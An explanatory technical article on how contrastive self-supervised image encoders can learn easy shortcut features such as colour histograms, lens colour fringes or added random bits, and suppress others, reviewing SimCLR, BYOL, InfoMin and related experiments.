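# Feature suppression and shortcut capture in self-supervised contrastive learning

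## How contrastive learning works and how it can miss a feature

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, most often photographs. The network, called the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding or representation, which engineers can later use for tasks such as classifying images or detecting objects in them.

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give two random crops of the same photograph similar embeddings and to give crops of other photographs different ones. If the photograph shows a brown dog on a lawn, one crop might contain the head and some grass, and the other a flank and a paw. An encoder can go a long way towards matching these crops by recognising dogs, but it can also do so by registering only how much brown and green each crop contains, which is much easier to measure. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties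 of Contrastive Losses*, use colour distribution and object class as their example of competing features. Both remain after cropping, and learning one can stop the encoder from learning the other.

Contrastive learning is a self-supervised method, meaning that it gets its training signal from the data itself rather than from human annotators. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) traces the contrastive loss back to 1993 and dates the current wave of self-supervised methods from 2020, when very large datasets and processors with enough memory became available. These methods are most attractive in fields such as medicine, where labels are expensive and the later task may not be known in advance.

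### One step of training

SimCLR, a 2020 method that much later work uses as a reference point, starts each training step with a batch of photographs. It makes two views of each by augmentation, which applies random alterations meant to leave what matters unchanged, such as cropping, resizing, blurring and shifting the colours. The colour shift is included because the encoder could otherwise match crops by colour. The encoder turns each view into an embedding, typically of 2,048 numbers. A second, much smaller network, the projector, turns the embedding into a shorter vector, often of 128 numbers. Scaling this vector to length one makes each view a point on a sphere. The loss function compares these points and returns a number, and gradient descent slightly changes the weights of both networks to lower that number. After training, engineers discard the projector and keep the encoder because,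 as Balestriero and colleagues report, the representation before the projector works better for later tasks.

Two views of one photograph form a positive pair, and views of the other photographs in the batch are negatives. SimCLR needs many negatives. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) gives 4,096 photographs as an example of the batch size SimCLR requires, which leaves each view with one positive and 8,190 negatives. The loss treats every photograph as its own class, whatever it shows, so it pushes photographs of two different dogs apart just as it does photographs of a dog and a harbour.

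### The loss, worked through once

The standard loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced in experiments on speech, images and text. In their speech experiments the positive was a later stretch of the same recording. For images, and for a single view $x$, it reads

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

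Here $s_+$ is the similarity between $x$ and its positive, and $s_1$ to $s_m$ are the similarities between $x$ and each of the $m$ negatives. The similarity of $x$ to another view $y$ is the product $f(x)^\top f(y)$, where $f$ is the encoder and projector together. Both vectors have length one, so the product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The constant $\tau$ is the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the positive out of all $m+1$ candidates, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

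Suppose $x$ is the first crop of the dog, $\tau$ is 0.5, and there are three negatives.

| Candidate | Similarity to $x$ | $e^{\text{similarity}/0.5}$ | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second crop of the dog (positive) | 0.9 | 6.05 | 57% |
| Chestnut horse in a meadow | 0.5 | 2.72 | 26% |
| Wheat field | 0.1 | 1.22 | 12% |
| Harbour | −0.3 | 0.55 | 5% |

The exponentials add up to 10.54, so the positive's share is 0.574 and the loss is −log 0.574, or 0.555. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) derives the gradient, which pushes each negative away from $x$ with a force proportional to its share, so the horse is pushed about five times as hard as the harbour.

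Lowering the temperature shifts more of the weight to the most similar negative. At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss for the same four similarities drops to 0.018, but the horse's share of the weight on the negatives rises from 61% to 98%. Training at a low temperature therefore mostly separates each image from the negatives most similar to it, which is harder than separating it from the rest.

The loss depends only on the four similarities. An encoder that measured only colour could produce them, since a chestnut horse in a meadow has much the same colours as a brown dog on a lawn. An encoder that recognised animals and ignored colour could produce the same four similarities, and the loss would again be 0.555.

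Van den Oord and colleagues show that the logarithm of the number of candidates, minus the average loss, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two things compared, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. An average loss of 0.555 with four candidates would guarantee at least 1.2 bits. The bound concerns only the amount of information, so those bits could be about colour or about species.

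### Pulling together and spreading out

Since the logarithm of a fraction is a difference, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\ell = \underbrace{-\,s_+/\tau}_{\text{alignment}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log\Big(e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i/\tau}\Big)}_{\text{uniformity}}$$

The terms "alignment" and "uniformity" come from *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020). Alignment is how close positive pairs are, and uniformity is how evenly all embeddings are spread over the sphere. In the dog example, the alignment part is −1.8 and the uniformity part is 2.355.

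If the encoder instead gives every image the same embedding, all four similarities become 1. The alignment term improves to −2, its best possible value, so training on that term alone could end there. But the uniformity term rises to 3.386, and the total loss rises from 0.555 to 1.386. The uniformity term, which contains the negatives, therefore keeps a contrastive encoder from mapping every image to a single point.

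Wang and Isola prove that this reading becomes exact as the number of negatives grows without limit. After subtracting the logarithm of that number, the loss converges to the sum of an alignment term and a spreading term. The alignment term is lowest exactly when the two views of every pair coincide, and a perfectly even distribution over the sphere minimises the spreading term wherever such a distribution is possible. With a finite set of photographs, no encoder can achieve both perfectly. Wang and Isola also trained an encoder to place small photographs on a circle, and found that contrastive training spread them more evenly than a random network or one trained on labels, while keeping positive pairs close. The exact shape of the spread seems to matter little. Chen and colleagues tried spreading the points over a cube and in a bell curve instead of over a sphere, and the resulting encoders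 performed about equally well once the projector was deep enough.

An encoder can have well-spread embeddings without keeping most of the information in its images. Suppose every photograph has one dominant hue, crops preserve it, and the hues in the collection cover the colour wheel evenly. An encoder that maps each photograph to its hue's position on the wheel is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform. No encoder onto the circle can have a lower limiting loss, yet this one's output contains no information about dogs beyond what can be inferred from their colour.

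Robinson and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that an image arises from several independent features, each distributed evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the one the embeddings lie on. For any one of these features, there is an encoder that reaches the minimum loss and separates all the feature's values, and another that reaches the same minimum but encodes nothing about the feature. The assumptions are idealised, and the theorem does not establish which of the two encoders training will find. It does show that an encoder can miss a feature even at the minimum loss, so training for longer will not necessarily fix the problem.

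### Reading out what the encoder represents

Researchers therefore measure features directly by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on its embeddings, using labels for the feature they care about. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum. Its accuracy on new images is called the linear readout. In image research, the labels are usually the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy.

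One encoder can score very differently on different features. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a speech encoder with InfoNCE, then tested how well linear classifiers could identify speakers and speech sounds from its output. The speaker classifier picked the right person out of 251 in 97.4% of cases, within about a point of a network trained on speaker labels from the start. The classifier for 41 speech sounds was right in 64.6% of cases, ten points below a fully supervised network.

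A linear readout can miss information that the embeddings contain. When the same researchers gave the speech-sound classifier a single hidden layer, its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 72.5%, so the embeddings held much of the missing information in a form that a weighted sum could not extract. Low linear accuracy is therefore somewhat better evidence that a feature is hard to extract than that it is absent. Chance is also too low a baseline for judging these accuracies. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network with random weights reaches 1.4% on ImageNet. For simple features such as colour, an untrained network can do far better than that.

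Studies seem to conflict on how well the loss predicts readout in practice. Wang and Isola found that better alignment and uniformity went with better performance on later tasks on standard image and text datasets. Robinson and colleagues used images built to contain several known features, and found that a lower loss went with better readout of colour but worse readout of shape and texture. The results probably differ because people have already tuned the augmentations in the standard recipes so that the features that survive are the ones relevant to the labels.

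*Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (Lee, 2025) gives some theoretical support for this. Lee starts from a supervised objective that draws each image towards the average embedding of its class and away from the nearest other class. The class average cannot be computed without labels, so Lee approximates it with the average over augmented views of the single image and derives a loss very close to InfoNCE. On this account, contrastive learning finds object classes to the extent that augmented views of one dog resemble dogs in general. When Lee added or removed augmentations in SimCLR, accuracy tended to be higher when the average over views was closer to the class average.

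### Shortcuts, suppression and two kinds of collapse

A shortcut is an easy feature that satisfies the training objective but does not help with the later task, so whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. For example, colour is a shortcut for a system that must name dog breeds, but not for one that writes captions.

Feature suppression occurs when an encoder fails to represent one feature because others already satisfy the objective. Robinson and colleagues define the extreme case, in which the distribution of the encoder's embeddings is the same whatever value the feature takes. Experimenters usually mean something milder, that a linear readout of the feature is much less accurate when an easier feature is available.

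In complete collapse, every input gets the same embedding. Chen and He induced this in SimSiam, a method without negatives, by removing the stop-gradient operation that prevents it. The loss quickly fell to its lowest possible value, the outputs stopped varying from image to image, and readout accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance. They cite the constant outputs, rather than the accuracy, as evidence of collapse, because a run that diverges can also score at chance.

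In dimensional collapse, embeddings differ from one another but fill only a few of the available dimensions. Negatives do not reliably prevent it. Jing, Vincent and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that the embeddings did not vary at all along some of their 128 dimensions (*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, 2021).

Unlike the other failures, complete collapse destroys every feature at once. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings occupy only part of the available space, and a feature that needs only a few dimensions can survive. Suppression affects a particular feature and can happen even when the embeddings fill the whole space, as in the encoder that sorts photographs by hue.

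### Methods without negatives, and current use

Several methods keep the positive pairs but drop the negatives, so each needs another way to prevent complete collapse. BYOL (Grill and colleagues) trains one network to predict the output of a second, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. SimSiam uses a single network and treats one of the two outputs as a constant when it computes the gradient. The loss in *Barlow Twins* (2021), as *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) explains, pushes each embedding dimension to agree with itself across the two views and to be uncorrelated with all the others. *VICReg* (2021) penalizes distance between the two views' embeddings, any dimension whose standard deviation falls below one, and correlation between dimensions. All four methods still require the two views to agree, so an easy feature that survives augmentation can still partly satisfy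 the objective.

Researchers still regularly use contrastive losses on images, and they often build new methods on SimCLR or study it directly. Lee used SimCLR for the 2025 experiments because so many later algorithms refer back to it. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) turns SimCLR into a probabilistic model and tests that model on five image collections. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trains SimCLR with and without the projector to find out what the projector does. Work on non-contrastive methods also continues, and *Radial-VCReg* (2026), for example, builds on VICReg.

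## Early shortcuts from lens colour fringes and colour histograms

Researchers encountered shortcuts in label-free vision about five years before SimCLR, while training networks on pretext tasks. A pretext task is a puzzle whose answer can be obtained from the image without human labelling. The answer itself isn't needed, but researchers hope that a network has to learn something about objects to get it right.

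### Locating a patch by its colour fringes

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut two square patches from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. Knowing what cats look like helps if one patch shows a cat's face and the other a paw. But a line or texture that runs from one patch into the next also reveals the answer, so they left a gap of half a patch's width between patches and shifted each one at random by up to seven pixels.

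These precautions were not enough. When Doersch and colleagues looked up which patches the network treated as similar, some patches matched others from the same place in different photographs, regardless of what they showed. The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different wavelengths of light slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the picture slightly towards the centre, relative to the red and blue parts. The mismatch grows towards the borders, where edges pick up thin fringes of green and magenta (red plus blue). The direction and width of the fringes are clues to where in the frame a patch lay. Once a network can locate both patches in the frame, it can work out their relative position without recognising what they show.

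To test this explanation, they trained another network to predict a patch's coordinates from the patch alone. It did poorly overall, but on the 10% of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

One of their two remedies removes the colour difference that makes the fringes visible. Writing each pixel as (red, green, blue), the axis from magenta to green is $a = [-1, 2, -1]$, and they multiplied every pixel by

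$$B = I - \frac{a^\top a}{a a^\top}$$

which subtracts whatever part of the colour lies along that axis. Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). Both are greys. The photographs look almost the same afterwards, but the error in predicting coordinates rose to 0.321, so less than half of the advantage over guessing remained. The alternative was cruder: throw away two of the three colour channels in each patch and put faint noise in their place, which leaves no second channel to compare with the first. Networks pretrained with either remedy did about equally well when Doersch and colleagues retrained them to detect objects. A later proposal, *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017), blurs the colour and leaves the brightness sharp, which hides the fringes while keeping more of the colour.

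### Jigsaw puzzles

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut each picture into nine tiles, shuffled them, and trained a network to predict which ordering they had used. A network can solve these puzzles by matching colours and lines at the edges of the tiles, without learning anything about the object pictured. They called such solutions shortcuts. They designed their network to process each tile separately and compare tiles only in its last layers. They also showed it each picture in about 69 different orderings, so that it could not tie a tile to one position.

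Three further precautions targeted pixel-level cues. Random gaps between tiles broke up continuous edges. Normalisation gave every tile the same average brightness and contrast. Colour-channel shifts of up to two pixels and the addition of greyscale pictures were meant to counter chromatic aberration. Abltion tests then removed the gaps, the normalisation and the colour shifts one at a time and measured both puzzle accuracy and later object-detection performance.

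| Precautions used | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Object detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 52.6 |
| All except colour shifts | 89 | 51.1 |
| All except normalisation | 90 | 43.5 |
| All except gaps | 98 | 47.7 |

Every omission made the network better at the puzzle and worse at detection, so puzzle accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm. The size of the puzzle gain is also a poor guide to the size of the detection loss. Leaving out normalisation raised puzzle accuracy by only two points and lowered detection by nine, while leaving out the gaps raised puzzle accuracy by ten and lowered detection by five. Leaving out the colour shifts lowered detection by 1.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where the puzzle task is said to need no handling of chromatic aberration.

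### Colour histograms in SimCLR

Doersch and colleagues had also considered training the network to spot a patch from a different photograph. They rejected this task as trivial because differences in colour and lighting would reveal the foreign patch. Patches from one photograph share their colours, so this cue could not help the network solve their own task. The cue is available in contrastive learning, because its negatives come from other photographs.

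The SimCLR paper plots histograms of pixel intensity, which count the pixels at each value and ignore their positions. Different crops of one photograph had similar histograms, and the histograms alone were enough to tell photographs apart. Google Research's *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR* gives matching colour histograms as an example of trivial agreement between views.

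SimCLR's remedy is colour distortion, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and sometimes removes colour altogether. Its developers tested augmentations singly and in pairs, measuring the linear readout of object class on ImageNet:

| Augmentation | Readout accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Cropping alone | 33.1 |
| Colour distortion alone | 18.8 |
| Cropping, then colour distortion | 56.3 |

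In SimCLR's experiments, random cropping combined with colour distortion worked better than any other pair of augmentations. With a single augmentation, the encoder could identify the positive pair almost perfectly, but a linear classifier trained on its features still performed poorly. Adding a second augmentation made the matching task harder and the representation much better.

These accuracies are somewhat low because the developers altered only one of the two views, to isolate the effect of each augmentation. Grill and colleagues reproduced SimCLR with both views altered and got 40.3% with cropping alone and 64.2% with cropping and colour distortion. With the full set of augmentations, they got 67.9%. Accuracy fell to 63.7% without the random colour shifts, 61.9% without the random conversion to greyscale, and 45.7% without either. Colour shifts and greyscale conversion each seem to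 block most of the colour shortcut on their own.

Two comparisons suggest that colour distortion helps by blocking a shortcut specific to the contrastive task. Raising its strength from an eighth of the standard setting to the full setting increased SimCLR's readout accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of networks trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Matching histograms does not help a network trained on labels, so the distortion has little to prevent. BYOL, which has no negatives, also loses less accuracy without colour distortion. Grill and colleagues report 59.4% for BYOL with cropping alone and 70.7% with colour distortion added, a gap half the size of SimCLR's, probably because BYOL's loss does not directly reward telling photographs apart. Colour changes do not replace cropping, though. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) reports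 that BYOL reached 55.3% with cropping alone and 33.8% with flips, blurring and colour changes but no cropping.

SimCLR also removed a shortcut unrelated to image content. It split each batch across many processors, and batch normalisation, a common network layer, normally rescales activations using the mean and variance of the images on the same processor. Both views of a photograph were on the same processor, so the encoder could match them partly by these shared statistics. SimCLR prevented this by computing the statistics across all processors.

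### What two views should share

By 2020 the field had a collection of tricks, each aimed at a particular cue. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, proposed a general rule, which they called InfoMin: two views should share the information that the later task needs and nothing else. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the best views $v_1$ and $v_2$ solve

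$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The constraint says that each view must be as informative about the label as the whole image is. Views that share too little lose part of what the task needs, and views that share too much carry irrelevant detail into the representation. Accuracy should therefore rise and then fall as the shared information shrinks. Tian and colleagues found this pattern when they used pairs of small patches as views and moved the patches apart. Accuracy peaked at an offset of 128 pixels, in a range from 64 to 384. Varying the strength of cropping or of colour distortion gave a similar curve. A stronger set of augmentations chosen on this principle reached 73.0% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

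Their most revealing experiment used an artificial dataset, Colourful Moving-MNIST, in which a handwritten digit drifts across a photograph. One view was a sequence of frames, and the other was a single later frame composed to share only chosen factors with the first: the digit, its position, the background, or some combination. They then measured how well a linear readout of the learned representation recovered each factor.

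| Shared by the views | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| Background and digit | 88.2 | 53.9 | 16.3 |
| Background and position | 88.8 | 53.8 | 15.9 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

There are ten digits and ten background classes, so guessing gives an error of about 90%. The readout got the digit wrong 14.5% of the time when the views shared digit and position, but did little better than guessing when they shared the background as well. This is a clear case of feature suppression, because the digit was as available as before but the encoder no longer represented it in a form that a linear readout could use. The digit also suppressed position. The readout located the digit to within about 4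 pixels when the views shared only position, and to within about 14 when they shared the digit too.

Tian and colleagues tentatively suggest that the background makes the contrastive task easier to solve because it carries more bits of information. Their theory does not predict the result. It assumes that an encoder keeps everything its two views share, so a shared background would add unneeded information but the encoder would still keep the digit. The advice to remove the background is right, but leaving it in does far more harm than the theory implies. Chen, Luo and Li soon studied this kind of competition between features with finer control, by adding random bits to images.

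### Choosing augmentations without labels

InfoMin's constraint includes the label $y$, so nobody can apply the rule exactly without knowing the task. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people usually design views from their knowledge of the domain. They also tried to learn views automatically by training a network to recolour images so that one colour channel shared as little information as possible with the other two. Without labels, the method was unstable and usually removed too much information. Starting from ordinary red, green and blue channels, it reached 82.4% accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, compared with 81.5% for the unaltered channels. Adding 5,000 labelled images raised accuracy to 86.0%. An existing colour format that separates brightness from colour gave 86.6% without any learning of views.

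An augmentation that helps on one task can also hurt on another. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) reports that removing colour augmentation lowered accuracy by 18% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, but raised it by 12.75% on Flowers-102, a flower classification dataset. Similarly, an encoder trained to ignore rotation loses information about which way up a picture is. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) points out that without labels there is no way to know in advance whether to include rotation augmentation.

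Contrastive learning is therefore unsupervised only in a limited sense. The loss uses no labels, but people who knew that the benchmark was about objects decided that colour was expendable. Later theory turns this decision into an assumption by defining "content" as whatever augmentation never changes. In practice, engineers rarely discard a feature completely. *Feature Dropout* (2022) observes that they could make an encoder blind to colour by converting every image to greyscale, but they don't, because many later tasks need colour. Random recolouring may work because it makes colour unreliable for matching while still letting the encoder learn some of it.

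### Removing shortcuts automatically

Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, tried to remove shortcuts without relying on researchers' intuition. They reasoned that features a network can easily exploit are also easy for an adversary to spoil. They placed a small image-editing network in front of the encoder and trained the two against each other. The encoder learned to solve the pretext task, while the editor learned to make the encoder fail and was penalised for changing the pixels too much.

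They first planted shortcuts in small photographs from ten classes. The pretext task was to predict how far an image had been rotated, and artificial colour fringes revealed the answer. Readout accuracy for object class fell from 81.8% on clean images to 19.3% with the fringes, and recovered to 73.5% when the editor was used. On ImageNet, the editor improved readout for all four pretext tasks they tried, by between 1.8 and 3.7 points. Its edits also indicated what the shortcuts were. For the patch-position task, it altered the colour fringes at sharp edges, a shortcut that Doersch and colleagues had found only through careful investigation. For a task much like contrastive learning, it changed the colour of the whole picture.

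With SimCLR, the editor mostly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, much as the hand-designed augmentations do. When Minderer and colleagues removed the colour and blur augmentations, the editor could recover part of the lost accuracy. When they added the editor to the full set of augmentations, ImageNet readout accuracy fell at every strength they tried, although the average score on a broader collection of 19 tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5 after fine-tuning.

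An editor of this kind cannot separate useless shortcuts from useful ones, so it obscured the eyes and noses of dogs as well as watermarks. Minderer and colleagues accept that nobody can know in advance which shortcuts will be useful, since a later task might be to find watermarks. They therefore gave the readout representations of both the edited and the original version of each image. They still used labels to choose the penalty on pixel changes, training with five different penalties and reporting the one with the best readout performance.

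Much larger training sets have since reduced the need for hand-picked augmentations, at least for some methods. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, trained DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, with cropping as the only augmentation and still got state-of-the-art results when the dataset was large enough. DINOv2 does not use InfoNCE, so the finding may not carry over to SimCLR. However, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that camera model and JPEG compression still affect which images large modern encoders represent as similar.

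## Adding digits and random bits to images

Chen and colleagues built datasets in which they could strengthen one feature step by step and measure how well a competing feature could still be read out from the representation. They did this because the moving-digit experiment could not show how strong an easy feature must be to displace another.

### Digits laid over photographs

The first dataset, DigitOnImageNet, combines photographs from ImageNet with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection for testing digit recognition. Each photograph has the pixels of one digit added to it in nine fixed places. Cropping and colour distortion are applied afterwards, so they alter the digits too, but a crop usually still contains at least one copy. Both the object and the digit are therefore shared features, and an encoder that represented both would do well on both readouts.

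The strength of the competing feature depended on the number of distinct digit images in the training set. If there were only one, every photograph would carry it, so it wouldn't help tell photographs apart. With 1,000 equally common digit images, recognising the one on a photograph narrows the candidates by a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits of information. Different images of the same numeral count separately because two handwritten 3s can differ enough to distinguish two photographs.

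As Chen and colleagues increased the number of digit images, digits could be classified more accurately from SimCLR's features, but accuracy on ImageNet classes fell sharply. Batch size and projector depth barely affected this trade-off. The contrastive loss tended to fall with more digit images, so the encoder was getting better at its training task while getting worse at recognising objects, much like the jigsaw networks trained without gaps between tiles.

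A network trained on the same pictures with ImageNet labels had almost the same accuracy regardless of the number of digit images. The pictures therefore still contained what a network needs to recognise the objects, and the digits had not simply made them harder to see.

### A large digit next to a small one

A digit printed nine times over a photograph is an odd sight, but photographs often contain two objects of different sizes. The MultiDigits dataset is a simple version of this case. Each image contains two handwritten digits, one of which stays small. The width of the other ranges from 20 to 80 pixels, so at its largest it has 16 times the area it started with. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR at two temperatures and measured the readout of the small digit:

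| Temperature | Second digit 20 pixels wide | Second digit 80 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.7% | 20.3% |
| 0.05 | 97.8% | 39.9% |

A network trained on labels identified the small digit with 99.0% accuracy, and an untrained network reached about 16.5%. So at the higher temperature, contrastive training with a large digit in the image left the small digit hardly easier to identify than it was with an untrained network.

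The lower temperature helped, although the readout still fell by more than half. It probably helped because it puts most of the weight on the most similar negatives. These are likely to be images whose large digits look alike, and the small digit is one of the few features that can separate them.

*Integrating Prior Knowledge in Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (Dufumier, Barbano and colleagues, 2022) points out that most ImageNet photographs centre on one object, so the dataset would not reveal this problem. An encoder could score well on ImageNet and still miss a cyclist next to a bus in a street scene.

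### Random bits in extra channels

RandBit, the third dataset, makes explicit how many bits of information the added feature contains, which is hard to determine for a handwritten digit. Chen and colleagues added $n$ channels to the usual red, green and blue ones, each holding one random bit repeated at every pixel. Dufumier and colleagues, who rebuilt the dataset for their own experiments, give the example of the number 21, which is 10101 in binary and so becomes five channels filled with 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Augmentation doesn't change these channels, so both views of an image carry the same code, which is unrelated to what the picture shows.

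Chen and colleagues added such bits to MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In all three, a few bits badly damaged the readout. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced it to the level of an encoder that ignores the picture. The codes contain slightly fewer bits of information than there are channels, because some images draw the same code by chance. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so their codes cannot contain more than about 15.6 bits, however many channels there are.

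Dufumier and colleagues trained two methods on their version of the CIFAR-10 dataset and measured the readout of object class, for which guessing gives 10%:

| Method | No bits | 5 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 79.4% | 68.7% | 13.7% | 10.1% |
| BYOL | 80.1% | 20.0% | 10.3% | 10.0% |

SimCLR's representation was moderately damaged with five added bits and almost useless with ten. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, yet ten bits displaced nearly everything the encoder would otherwise have learned from the image.

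An untrained network would probably beat these scores, since random weights preserve some information about the picture. Training seems to have removed that information, plausibly because of the alignment part of the loss. Two crops of a picture never match exactly, so any trace of the picture in the embedding pulls the two views slightly apart, while the random bits match perfectly.

### Changing the loss, the batch and the method

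Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. They replaced InfoNCE with a loss that spreads the embeddings differently, and they varied the batch size from 128 to 8,192. They also used momentum contrast, which keeps embeddings from earlier batches and so can supply far more negatives than one batch contains, up to 131,072 in their tests. None of this prevented the damage, which on MNIST affected networks of every size they tried. A lower temperature, or more weight on the spreading part of the loss, helped slightly, but those settings also gave worse results on images without added bits. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) reports that larger embeddings reduced the damage somewhat, but not on MNIST with 15 bits.

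The same team ran only preliminary experiments with BYOL, which has no negatives, and found that it was affected too. BYOL appears to be affected more than SimCLR, since Dufumier and colleagues found that adding five bits lowered BYOL's score by 60 points and SimCLR's by 11.

This is surprising, because BYOL depends less on colour distortion than SimCLR does. In the same paper, leaving it out on CIFAR-10 lowered BYOL's score by only 3 points and SimCLR's by 18. The reason may be that the random bits are a more exact shortcut than colour. Cropping changes a picture's colours a little, so colour predicts the other view only roughly. The random bits predict it perfectly, and once BYOL's prediction is perfect, distinguishing images further doesn't reduce its loss. SimCLR still has to use the picture to separate images that share a five-bit code.

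### How a few bits use up the loss

Chen and colleagues write that they do not fully understand the cause, but they offer two conjectures. One is saturation, meaning that a few bits of shared information may already bring the contrastive loss so close to its minimum that learning anything else would barely lower it.

An idealised calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Take one view, the anchor, with one positive and $m$ negatives. Suppose that the encoder registers only the random bits and separates the codes perfectly. Views with the same code then have identical embeddings, with a similarity of 1, and views with different codes lie so far apart that their exponentials are negligible. If $C$ of the negatives happen to share the anchor's code, the loss is

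$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{1/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau} + C\,e^{1/\tau}} = \log(1 + C)$$

The encoder cannot tell the positive from those $C$ negatives, so it spreads its probability evenly over $1 + C$ candidates. The average of $\log(1 + C)$ over all anchors is the loss that remains after the encoder has learned the code. With $n$ random bits there are $2^n$ possible codes, and on average $m/2^n$ negatives share the anchor's. For 256 negatives this gives:

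| Random bits | Possible codes | Average number of negatives with the anchor's code | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 256 | 5.55 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The remaining loss is the most that learning from the picture could still remove, because only the picture can separate two images with the same code. With 12 bits, about 94% of anchors have no negative with the same code in the batch, so learning from the picture cannot reduce their loss.

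Ignoring the negatives with different codes changes the loss very little when the temperature is low. If different codes have perpendicular embeddings and the temperature is 0.1, each of these negatives has $e^{-10}$ times the weight of the positive, and 256 of them add only about 0.01 to the loss. At a temperature of 0.5, they would keep the loss from falling below roughly 3.6. Learning from the picture would not remove that remainder either, since hundreds of embeddings cannot all point away from one another and can be little more than perpendicular on average. The calculation also assumes that the encoder learns the code perfectly, which real encoders only approach.

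A similar limit applies to the lower bound on mutual information that van den Oord and colleagues derived from the loss. The bound cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, so with 257 candidates it is at most about eight bits, however much information the two views share.

To test saturation directly, Chen and colleagues made images that consisted only of binary channels and trained a network on just the spreading part of the loss. The loss stopped improving after a few bits, and the exact point depended somewhat on the temperature and batch size.

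Larger batches raise this ceiling very slowly. Each added bit doubles the number of codes and halves the number of negatives that share the anchor's code, so the batch has to double to compensate. With 12 random bits, an encoder would need 4,096 negatives to have as much left to learn as it does with eight bits and 256 negatives. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is more than most datasets contain. They regard this as one of the main reasons contrastive learning depends on augmentation. If the loss can only capture a few bits, augmentation has to ensure that those bits are useful.

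### What saturation leaves unexplained

Saturation cannot be the whole explanation, because larger batches would then have helped more than they did. A batch of 8,192 images gives each view 16,382 negatives. With 12 random bits, about four of those negatives share the anchor's code, and the remaining loss is about 1.5 instead of 0.04. A loss that large should push the network strongly to learn from the picture. Yet larger batches and larger memories had little or no effect in the experiments, and Chen and colleagues conclude that reducing saturation may not be enough. The BYOL results are also hard to explain by saturation, since BYOL uses no negatives.

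Their other conjecture is that a competing feature divides the dataset into smaller ones. If every image had its own code, the encoder could match all views using the codes alone. If several images share a code, the encoder needs the pictures only to tell those few apart, so it in effect learns from a much smaller dataset. Dufumier and colleagues calculate that the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 give about 1,560 images per code with five bits, about 49 with ten, and fewer than one with 20. A larger batch cannot change these numbers, which may be why it helps so little.

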